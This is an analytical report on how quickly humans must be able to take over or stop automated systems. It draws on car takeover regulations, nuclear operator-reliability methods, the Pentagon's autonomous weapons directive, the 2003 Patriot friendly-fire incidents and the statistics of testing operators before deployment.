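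The provisions on the transition demand give no reason for choosing ten seconds. Two reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues offer some support for it. In the first, which covered 11 studies, the reviewers judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In the second, which covered 17, they concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, but that the driver's state and the situation also mattered. Neither review shows why the regulation's drafters chose that figure. Ten seconds is defensible, but the experiments don't show that it is a better choice than eight or twelve.

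The regulation also requires the car to confirm that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand. If a manufacturer used each limit in full, a car could travel for 55 seconds after its driver fell asleep before it began to stop, covering almost two kilometres at 130 km/h. This is acceptable only because the car can drive itself in the meantime. A Level 2 car needs a faster check because it relies on its driver to catch mistakes.

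### The newer UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will be blocked if more than a fifth of them do.

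*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the rules for handing over control. The rules distinguish features that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, from features that never need one. A car with the first kind must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. Under guidance that SAE proposed in April 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both kinds of feature would have to aim to stop the car in a safe location, even when a fallback user is present.

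A fixed countdown gives a sleeping driver and an alert one the same ten seconds, a weakness that a readiness check addresses. But readiness is harder to measure than time. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 amendment concerning a criterion for whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. A daydreaming user could also meet this criterion.

Manufacturers will also have to make more of the safety argument themselves. Officials told the forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring after approval (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

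### Why an average takeover time misleads

Accidents depend on the slowest drivers, so an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds doesn't show that a ten-second limit is long enough. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish which time budget is safe.

As an illustration, suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal curve. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the spread on the logarithmic scale 0.5. The chance that a takeover lasts longer than t seconds is then

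P(longer than t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/2.5) ÷ 0.5),

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. The average is 2.8 seconds, and 95% of drivers respond within 5.7. Yet about 1 in 360 still takes more than ten seconds. In a fleet with a million takeovers a year, that would be about 2,800 drivers.

The spread matters as much as the median. In the last column below, the median is still 2.5 seconds but the spread is raised to 0.7, which increases the average only to 3.2 seconds.

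| Time limit | Too slow, spread 0.5 | Too slow, spread 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 in 12 | 1 in 6 |
| 7 s | 1 in 51 | 1 in 14 |
| 10 s | 1 in 360 | 1 in 42 |
| 15 s | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 190 |

At ten seconds, the larger spread produces more than eight times as many late takeovers. Across the experiments, takeover times also tended to vary more when the mean was longer (the correlation between standard deviation and mean was 0.82), so a distraction that adds a second to the average is likely to delay the slowest drivers by more than a second.

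The lognormal shape is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted the averages of their studies better than a normal curve, but that is weak evidence about individual drivers. The averages also leave out participants in some experiments who never responded.

The curve of response times doesn't cover people who never respond. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is asleep and won't wake, while the rest follow the example with a spread of 0.5. Extending the time limit from ten to fifteen seconds cuts failures from 3.8 to 1.2 in 1,000, but no extension can bring them below one in 1,000. Reducing them further requires a car that can stop safely without its driver.

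The consequences of a late takeover therefore depend on the machine. For the 1 in 360, a car under Regulation 157 would stop, possibly in a motorway lane, which is dangerous but far better than driving on blindly. A Level 2 car may have no way to compensate for their delay.

### Estimating the chance of no response

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, because the crew of a reactor may have to shut it down before the pressure rises too far. In 1984, Hannaman and colleagues proposed the *human cognitive reliability* method, which estimates how likely it is that a crew has still not responded after a given time. The formula is

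P(no response by time t) = exp(−[(t/M − B) ÷ A]^C),

where M is the median response time and A, B and C depend on how familiar the task is. For times shorter than B × M, the probability is 1. An analyst first adjusts the usual median for the crew's experience, their stress and the quality of their instruments:

M = usual median × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃).

In a published example, an automatic shutdown fails and the crew has to insert the control rods by hand. The median response time is usually 25 seconds, with 10 to detect the failure and 15 to act. Stress adds 28% (K₂ = 0.28) and the other two factors are zero, so the adjusted median, M, is 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds, about 2.5 times M. The last column gives the result for each type of task.

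| Type of task | A | B | C | No response within 79 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled: practised until nearly automatic | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3% (1 in 340) |
| Rule-based: following a known procedure | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6% (1 in 16) |
| Unfamiliar: working out what to do | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 13% (1 in 8) |

The example treats the shutdown as skill-based because the crew has trained for it and has only one option. An analyst who classified it as rule-based would expect about 20 times as many failures from the same crew with the same median response time. The method does not fully specify how to choose between these categories.

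The estimated failure rate is also very sensitive to the median, M. If M were 40 seconds instead of 32, the skilled crew's failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 2%. The example gives no source for its 25 seconds, and such figures often come from expert judgement.

Critics also object that the curves don't distinguish a crew that never noticed the alarm from one that noticed but responded slowly, although the two problems need different remedies. The curves leave out people who respond in time but do the wrong thing. Because the data came from simulated nuclear control rooms, critics doubt that the method applies elsewhere.

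The takeover example supports that last doubt. With a median of 2.5 seconds and a limit of ten, the formula puts the chance of no response at about 1 in 225,000 for a skilled task and 1 in 27 for an unfamiliar one. The lognormal curve gave 1 in 360. All three curves have the same median, so they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with 26 drivers. Distinguishing them would require far more takeovers than most studies have recorded.

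## What does it mean to act in time with the operator's intentions?

Regulators of automated cars measure takeover time in seconds, but the weapons rule from which Firlej and Taeihagh took their timing requirement gives no number. It requires the machine's timing to match a person's intentions, so a strike after ten minutes could fit one commander's intentions but not another's.

### One clause in two versions

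The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it in 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that both kinds "complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that couldn't do so had to end the engagement or seek more operator input before continuing.

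The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps this clause but rewords it, along with some related provisions.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon complies | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
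| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | End the engagement, or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses contact | It must not select new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| What an urgent-need waiver can cover | The senior review, except its legal review | The senior review and all its checks |

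Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That is broadly fair, but some of the new wording matters. "Sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure", but more realistic, since testing can't guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war. The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

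The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the clause stricter. Read literally, the 2012 wording allowed a weapon to request input from its operator and continue without receiving any. The 2023 wording requires it to wait for the input.

The geographic limit also keeps the drone within the area its operator considered, which a time limit can't do. A drone that flies at 150 km/h can be 50 kilometres away after 20 minutes, among people and buildings the operator never took into account.

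A weapon can get input only if it has a working link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes how most of today's unmanned systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. A weapon that has lost its link and can't keep to the limits can comply only by ending the engagement. An enemy could therefore disarm a fully compliant weapon by jamming it, which gives armed forces a reason to set the limits as loosely as they can.

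### Training, displays and reviews

Firlej and Taeihagh's conditions for weapons don't mention qualifications, but both versions of the directive require the armed services to certify their operators' training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. As with California's remote drivers, the organisation that needs the operators also certifies them. Neither version specifies a number of training hours, a test, or how often operators must requalify. The services must periodically review the training, which could reveal an outdated course but not an operator who has forgotten what it taught.

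Displays and controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version adds the example of a display that clearly shows which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will. The requirement that trained operators understand the display is somewhat circular, because a confusing display could meet it if the training were long enough.

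Neither version sets out a procedure for overriding a weapon. The closest thing to a deadline for the operator is in the glossary, which defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Like the time budget for a takeover, this deadline depends on when the harm would occur. But the definition doesn't account for the time an operator needs to notice the problem, or specify who decides what damage is acceptable.

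Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, they verify that the design will complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. Before fielding, they verify training, displays, legal review and testing under realistic conditions, but they don't have to confirm that the finished weapon meets the timing requirement. The directive's chapter on testing doesn't list timing among its aims either, although the policy relies on that testing for confidence that weapons will keep to their timeframe. Realistic tests might well reveal a weapon that acts too late.

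Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they engage objects and not people. A sensible argument for this exemption is that the commander's wishes are rarely in doubt when a missile is approaching the base. But these weapons also give a person the least time to intervene, and they skip the only review that explicitly checks timing.

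Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, unless they have a mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could technically run autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. For those weapons, the requirement that a person choose the target is an instruction that users could ignore under pressure.

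In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review and its checks. The weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment, undergo rigorous testing and complete its engagements in time, and the armed services must still conduct their own legal reviews. But under a waiver, nobody outside the service that wants the weapon has to check that it meets the timing requirement before soldiers use it.

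### Early, late and out of date

The directive doesn't define "intentions". On the plainest reading, an intention is whatever the order states, including its deadline. Armies also use the term *commander's intent* for the purpose behind an order. Knowing that purpose allows subordinates to adapt when the plan no longer fits. It is harder for a machine to work out what the commander would want after something unexpected has happened than to store a deadline. The directive also refers to commanders and operators together but gives no rule for when they want different things.

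An invented example shows why speed alone doesn't make a weapon timely. At 14:00, a commander sends out a loitering weapon to strike a missile launcher beside a road. The weapon is a drone that circles over an area until it finds its target, then dives into it, which takes 40 seconds. Farm workers will leave the road by 14:05 and a friendly patrol will arrive at 14:20, so the order is valid for strikes between those times.

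| When the weapon finds the launcher | Impact if it attacks at once | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:00 | 14:01:40 | Too early: the workers are still there |
| 14:12:00 | 14:12:40 | In time |
| 14:19:30 | 14:20:10 | Too late: the patrol has arrived |
| 14:12:00, but the launcher's crew surrendered at 14:10 | 14:12:40 | Within the period, but the commander no longer wants the strike |

A faster weapon would do no better in the first case, because it should keep circling until 14:04:20 and then attack if the launcher is still there. In the third case, the order was still valid when the weapon found the launcher but would have expired before impact. A weapon must therefore compare the deadline with the expected time of its effect, not the time of its decision.

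The surrender is the hardest case, because nothing in the order has changed. Suppose the weapon can break off its dive until five seconds before impact, a cancellation takes one second to reach it, and the operator needs 25 seconds to understand news of the surrender and react. The news must then reach the operator at least 31 seconds before impact. Since the dive lasts 40 seconds, the operator can stop it only if the news comes in the first nine seconds.

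If jamming blocks the cancellation, only the expiry time prevents the weapon from carrying out an outdated order later. Suppose commanders change their minds at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that an order has become outdated after t minutes is then

P(outdated) = 1 − e^(−t/120),

or 8% after ten minutes, 15% after twenty and 39% after an hour. The real rate would depend on the operation, and a battle can turn all at once.

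Short-lived orders stay closer to what the commander wants, but they create more work. An operator who must renew the orders of 20 weapons every ten minutes has 120 renewals to approve an hour. At 25 seconds each, these take 50 minutes of each hour and leave little time to think about any of them. Hourly renewal would take about eight minutes, but four in ten orders could be outdated by the time they expired.

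### The rule in a form that engineers can test

The timing requirement can be put as a rule: after every order, the effect follows within d seconds while the order is valid; otherwise the system stops and asks. If an order arrives at time t and is valid from time a to time b, the system must meet two conditions:

1. By t + d, or by b if that comes first, the system has either produced the effect or stopped and asked the operator.
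2. The system never produces the effect before a or after b.

In the example, t is 14:00, a is 14:05, b is 14:20 and d is 1,200 seconds. For an order to break off an attack, d might be two seconds. The people who specify the system would have to calculate d for each kind of order from the time available before harm, and the directive does not include that calculation.

Engineers could check both conditions against a log that records each order, its period of validity, the system's questions and the time of the effect. Two engineers reading the same log should reach the same answer, which makes the rule much easier to test than the directive's reference to intentions.

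One weakness of the rule is that a weapon that always stops to ask, and never attacks, would satisfy both conditions. The Pentagon anticipated a similar problem, stating in its 2023 glossary that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets". A usable specification would need a third condition, such as a minimum share of valid orders that the system must complete without asking again.

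Stopping can also be dangerous. The loitering weapon can keep circling, but an air-defence system that stops to wait for the operator's input may let a missile through, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. For such systems, designers would have to replace "stops" in the rule with the least harmful thing the machine can do while it waits. Some weapons can't stop after a certain point, so the rule must require the system to request the operator's input before that point.

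The rule covers only the intentions included in the order. For example, a strike at 14:12:40 meets both conditions even though the launcher's crew has surrendered. A weapon that could recognise a surrender might avoid this mistake, but it would have to respond to something other than the time.

### Responding to reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed such a standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that people can have meaningful control over a machine even when nobody is steering it or approving its actions. They set two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands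 what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Tracking explains what went wrong in the surrender case better than the timing rule does. The commander had a reason to attack as long as the crew could fire the launcher. That reason disappeared at 14:10, but the weapon's behaviour didn't change. Tracking also explains why pressing a button isn't enough, since an operator can approve every strike while the machine doesn't respond to facts that would have made the operator refuse.

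Testers could probably measure part of this condition. It concerns what the machine would do if the reasons were different, so they could build pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact. Some pairs would differ in a fact that would change the commander's decision, such as whether an ambulance is parked beside the launcher. Others would differ in an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the tarpaulin over the launcher. Suppose the weapon correctly holds back in 90 of 100 ambulance pairs and changes its behaviour in 5 of 100 tarpaulin pairs. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the weapon responds no more to relevant facts than to irrelevant ones.

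Such a score depends heavily on the pairs the testers choose. An ambulance in full view is easier to recognise than one half hidden by a wall, so the same weapon could score 0.95 in one laboratory and 0.6 in another. More basically, testers can include only reasons they have thought of, whereas commanders most need a weapon to respond sensibly to events nobody foresaw. A high score would be good evidence that the weapon responds to the listed reasons, but only weak evidence that it responds to others.

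People can also disagree about which reasons count. The passenger in an automated car may want to arrive quickly, while other road users want it to drive slowly. A car that keeps to the speed limit responds to the other road users' reasons over the passenger's. Measurement can't settle whose reasons should take priority. Someone has to make that moral and political choice before anyone can score how well the car responds to reasons.

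Tracking doesn't include a time limit either. A weapon that recognises the ambulance three seconds before impact has responded to the right fact, but too late to break off the dive. Even a good measure of tracking would therefore need the timing rule, so that testers count a response only if it comes early enough to change the outcome.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that destroys missiles and aircraft, and its crew can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18. Three people died in the two incidents, according to the US Army. The US Army Research Laboratory reports that the two incidents made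 up 18% of Patriot's engagements in that phase of the war, which would be two out of eleven.

The Register (2004) describes the British Ministry of Defence's findings on the Tornado. The Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that could have corrected the mistake. According to the ministry's summary, the crew had about a minute to decide.

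The crew formally had complete control, because nothing would have happened without their decision to fire. But almost everything they could check in that minute came from the system that had made the error, and their training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A slower decision would have been better, though the crew had good reason not to wait, since they believed a missile was about to hit them.

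The Tornado case also shows the limits of the timing clause. The crew intended to shoot at once, and Patriot did so. On a strict reading, the system completed the engagement in a timeframe consistent with its operators' intentions, even though those intentions rested on a false belief that the system had caused.

In the second shootdown, by contrast, the system fired before anyone intended it to. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). Patriot had detected what looked like a ballistic missile, and a headquarters ordered a battery to ready its launchers. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The timing clause would have prohibited this had it existed in 2003.

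The British inquiry considered the crew that attacked the Tornado fully trained, while The Register quotes a description of them as "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". Both can be true, since the crew's courses had concentrated on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, so some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had declined. The directive now requires a certificate of training, which would not have revealed that gap.

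A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. It found that the system's operation had been largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that they needed more involvement and control. It also criticised the system's poor ability to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that this problem was "not exactly a surprise".

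More human involvement would probably have helped with the F/A-18, because a separate order to fire would have given someone a chance to object. Whether it would have saved the Tornado is less clear, because the operators who shot it down were already making the decision themselves. A right to refuse protects people only if the operator can tell when to refuse. The operators who fired on the Tornado needed an independent source of information, such as a data link to headquarters, or a rule that made them hold fire a little longer.

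### Weapons talks and new US rules in 2026

The same difficulty has come up in United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. One proposal would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". According to a UN transcript, one delegation called this impossible for air defence, because threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully.

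The objection is strong against a requirement to approve each shot, but a capacity to intervene doesn't require constant control. A crew could switch an air-defence system off between attacks, and a commander could limit in advance where, when and against what it may fire. Those limits take effect before the first missile appears, so they don't depend on anyone's reaction time, but someone has to foresee problems such as a friendly aircraft with a broken identification system.

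The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft of the convention's expert group, includes a clause on guidance, training and instructions for operators. Human Rights Watch (2026) has urged governments to keep two other provisions in the text: that only a human may change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and that people must be able to deactivate or neutralise it. Neither provision specifies how quickly deactivation must work. A switch that takes ten seconds would be adequate while the loitering weapon is circling but too slow in the last ten seconds of its dive.

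The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report went to the convention's Review Conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Adopting a report by consensus commits states to much less than a treaty would, and the December 2025 draft treated every agreed passage as provisional until governments had agreed on everything.

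The United States has preferred a looser standard. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that when other governments pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", US representatives declined fixed thresholds and kept to the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". No single time limit would suit every weapon, but governments could require each military to set one for each type and record how it arrived at that limit.

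On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego then asked how the department would prevent a hurried rewrite from causing friendly-fire incidents. In his letter, Gallego (2026) was particularly concerned about changes that would shorten testing or reduce operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September without any public sign of a new version. Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

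CSIS wants the new directive to cover targeting software as well as the weapons it commands. This matters for timing because a drone might promptly and exactly carry out an order that came from a program. The drone's timing would then match the program's instructions, and the timing clause would have little force unless the directive also covered the program and identified the person whose intentions the program was supposed to serve.

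The United States and China have so far stated only a general principle. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in December, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither version covers the operator's training or the time a person needs to intervene, and human involvement alone did not prevent the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado.

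## Why is it hard to test these requirements before deployment?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training. To find the weakness beforehand, the US Army would have had to show ordinary crews a convincing false alarm, cut their link to headquarters and give them about a minute to decide. Crews would probably have done well in a test with ballistic missiles, which Patriot officers mainly trained against.

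A useful test must show that the intended operators, using the version of the system to be deployed, respond correctly and within the time available in the rare situations that matter. A test that doesn't meet all of these conditions can mislead. Professional test drivers may do better than customers, an older version of the software may give more warning, a fast response may be the wrong one, and a common hazard may be easier to handle than a rare one.

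In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly describe a standby operator as a safety function. Developers who rely on one must therefore argue that the operator will intervene reliably. According to the paper, discussions of autonomous systems often ignore or play down the need for this argument.

### Measuring readiness and intention

No instrument can measure readiness or intention directly, so testers use proxies. For readiness, they can record where drivers look, whether they hold the wheel or how quickly they answer a prompt. For intention, they can use the written order or the operator's own account.

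Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drivers aren't ready to take over, because 30 are looking away and 20 are daydreaming with their eyes on the road. A perfect gaze camera detects the first 30 and passes the other 970, about 2% of whom aren't ready. A laboratory that tested the camera only on where people were looking would find no errors.

A proxy can become less informative once manufacturers design for it. For example, if a car repeats an alert until its drivers touch the wheel, they will touch it more often, but they may learn to do so while still watching a film.

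The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has some of the most detailed guidance on measuring operators' performance. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) calls for measures that accurately represent what testers want to know, give repeatable results, are sensitive enough, rely on easily observed behaviour and disturb the operator as little as possible. These aims conflict when testers measure awareness. They could pause a simulator and ask operators what they think is happening, but asking alerts the operators that something may be wrong. The NRC recommends comparing related measures, such as a questionnaire and an observer's rating, and investigating any disagreement between them.

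Operators' intentions are even harder to test. Asking operators what they want before the machine acts may prompt them to form an intention they didn't have, and if testers ask afterwards, knowing the outcome may influence the answers. Weapons testers could have commanders list in advance the strikes they would want in each scenario, then compare the weapon's behaviour with the list. But a commander at a desk, with all the facts, may want something different from a crew that believes a missile is approaching.

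### One surprise per person

People often behave differently when they know they are being tested. The NRC warns that participants may want a particular result, try to give the testers what they seem to want, guess how their performance ought to vary, or try to excel because someone is watching. Trying to excel is a particular problem for tests of attention, because a driver in an hour-long laboratory test is less likely to take out a phone than the same driver on the way home from work.

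Researchers can hide the purpose of an experiment, for example by presenting it as a study of comfort. But this works only until the first emergency, after which the participant expects another.

People take over faster the second time, so an average over repeated trials understates how long the first takeover takes, which is the one that matters most. A driver who needs 3.5 seconds for the first takeover and 2.5 seconds for each of the next nine has an average of 2.6 seconds.

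Testing on a public road also creates an ethical problem. Staging a hazard without warning exposes the driver to a danger they haven't agreed to, but a warning would remove the surprise. A closed track with soft obstacles is safer, but its appearance can lead drivers to expect a hazard.

### What a simulator leaves out

Researchers can stage a crash in a simulator without hurting anyone, but participants know they can't get hurt. This could bias the results in either direction. People who feel safe may think more clearly than they would in a real emergency, or they may take the task less seriously and respond late. Without comparable results from real vehicles, researchers can't tell which effect is larger, so they can't correct the bias by adding a standard number of seconds to measured response times.

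Boredom is also difficult to reproduce. A 40-minute session is long enough for attention to decline, but it can't recreate the confidence a driver gains from six months without a problem.

The NRC notes that a test may also fail to reproduce the conflict between productivity and safety. A remote assistant in an experiment can take a minute to study a confusing picture, but at work other cars may be waiting and a manager may be counting how many requests each assistant handles. An assistant who passes the test could still make hasty decisions on a busy evening.

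### When an update changes the task

Test results apply to the version of the system that the operators used. Suppose a software update makes a car better at handling roadworks, so that it asks its driver for help once a month instead of once a week. Although the alert, display and controls haven't changed, drivers now get about a quarter of the practice and have less reason to expect a request, so the takeover times measured before the update may no longer apply.

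An engineer who compared only the screens and buttons would miss this change. Under the broader criterion in the NRC's review plan for nuclear plants, even a small modification leads to a human factors review if it affects people's tasks, the sequence or timing of their actions, or their overall workload, and could be significant for safety. The NRC's guide also covers the opposite problem, in which experienced operators struggle with a new control because they have learned the old one too well.

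Some systems keep learning, so they change even without an update. Tate, Grier and colleagues conclude in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) that most such systems will need continuous certification, because their capabilities and limits are unlikely to stay as they were when first certified. Tests of their operators would go out of date just as quickly.

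### How many trials are enough?

Even a perfectly realistic test would need a large number of people. Let p be the true probability that an operator responds late or wrongly. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

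The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above this limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that fewer than 1 response in 1,000 is late, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a single late response. If each person can be surprised only once, the test needs about 3,000 people. The 129 takeover experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected had 4,556 participants in total, who used many different systems.

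A good system could easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time. A developer can allow one failure, but then needs about 4,740 people to reach the same conclusion.

These numbers apply to one situation, one class of operator and one version of the software. Testing five rare situations separately would take 15,000 people. A company that released an update every month and repeated even the simplest test each time would need 36,000 people a year. If the test had to include a quiet month before each of 3,000 surprises, it would take one person 250 years, or 3,000 people a month.

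Developers could try to test fewer people by concentrating on those most likely to fail. Suppose that 1% of drivers are drowsy and that only drowsy drivers ever respond late. If a test of 30 drowsy drivers found that all of them responded in time, it would show that fewer than 1 in 10 drowsy drivers is late, and therefore fewer than 1 in 1,000 drivers overall. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but the calculation assumes that alert drivers are never late, and checking that to the same standard would take about 3,000 alert drivers.

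Extrapolating from a smaller test also requires an assumption about the slowest drivers, because two groups with the same median response time can have very different shares of late responses, as the takeover curves showed.

### Failures with a shared cause

The 3/n rule works only if the trials are independent. Suppose a company tests 100 people a day for 30 days, and all 3,000 respond in time. Suppose also that on some days, none of them in the test, a low sun hides the hazard and everyone fails to respond in time. Because the company tested on only 30 days, such days could make up nearly 10% of all days. The overall failure rate could then be nearly 10%, about a hundred times the 0.1% limit that 3,000 independent trials would suggest.

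Repeated trials with the same people cause a similar problem, because someone who is slow once will probably be slow again. Statisticians often approximate this effect with an effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 300 people do ten trials each and r is 0.3, the 3,000 trials count as only about 810. The upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 270. If r is 1, the nine additional trials per person add nothing.

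A second check also helps less when the same things mislead both checkers. Suppose a remote assistant wrongly clears a car to pass a school bus in 1 of 100 cases. If two assistants make mistakes independently, both will be wrong in only 1 of 10,000. But if a tenth of each assistant's mistakes come from pictures that would mislead anyone, both will be wrong in about 1 of 925. The company would have to show both assistants the same pictures to discover this, because testing them on different ones wouldn't reveal it.

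### How nuclear regulators test operators

The nuclear industry has the strongest established practice for this kind of test, partly because some plants relied on people instead of fire protection. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables for both the main and back-up equipment needed to shut down the reactor safely. The NRC later required plants to protect such equipment with a three-hour fire barrier. Plants could instead use a one-hour barrier or six metres of clear space if they also had fire detectors and automatic extinguishing systems.

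In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material proved unable to resist fire for as long as required. Some nuclear plants then relied on operators to go to valves and circuit breakers during a fire and set them by hand. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) gives the regulator's staff criteria for deciding whether these actions are an acceptable substitute.

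The method compares the *time available* for an action with the *time required*. The time available runs from the first sign that the action is necessary until harm occurs. The time required includes working out what is wrong, fetching equipment, walking to the right place, carrying out the action and checking that it worked. An action is *feasible* if a crew can complete it within the time available, even if it succeeds in only one of three attempts. It is *reliable* only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

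In one of the NRC's examples, a fire threatens a plant's cooling system. Two operators must help switch to the back-up system and make sure the fire can't interfere with it. Six experts looked at the times from an assumed demonstration and estimated how long each step might take in a real fire.

| Step | Demonstration | Experts' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire | 5 min | 5 min |
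| Bring both operators to the control room for instructions | 3 min | 3–5 min |
| Go to their positions and report by radio | 4 min | 4–7 min |
| Start the back-up system and stop the main one | 1 min | 1–2 min |
| Switch off the power to three valves so that they stay in place | 3 min | 4.5–6 min |
| Close a valve by hand | 4 min | 5–14 min |
| Go to another room and disconnect the main pump | 3 min | 3–7 min |
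| Check the result from the control room | 1 min | 1–2 min |
| **Total** | **24 min** | **28–46 min** |

The experts considered delays that a demonstration couldn't safely include, such as smoke, water on the floor and communication problems, as well as differences between people. In a harder version, in which three valves had already closed by mistake, the demonstration time rose to 32 minutes, and the experts' additions brought it to between 43 and 60 minutes. They concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC presents this margin as an illustration and doesn't require it in every case.

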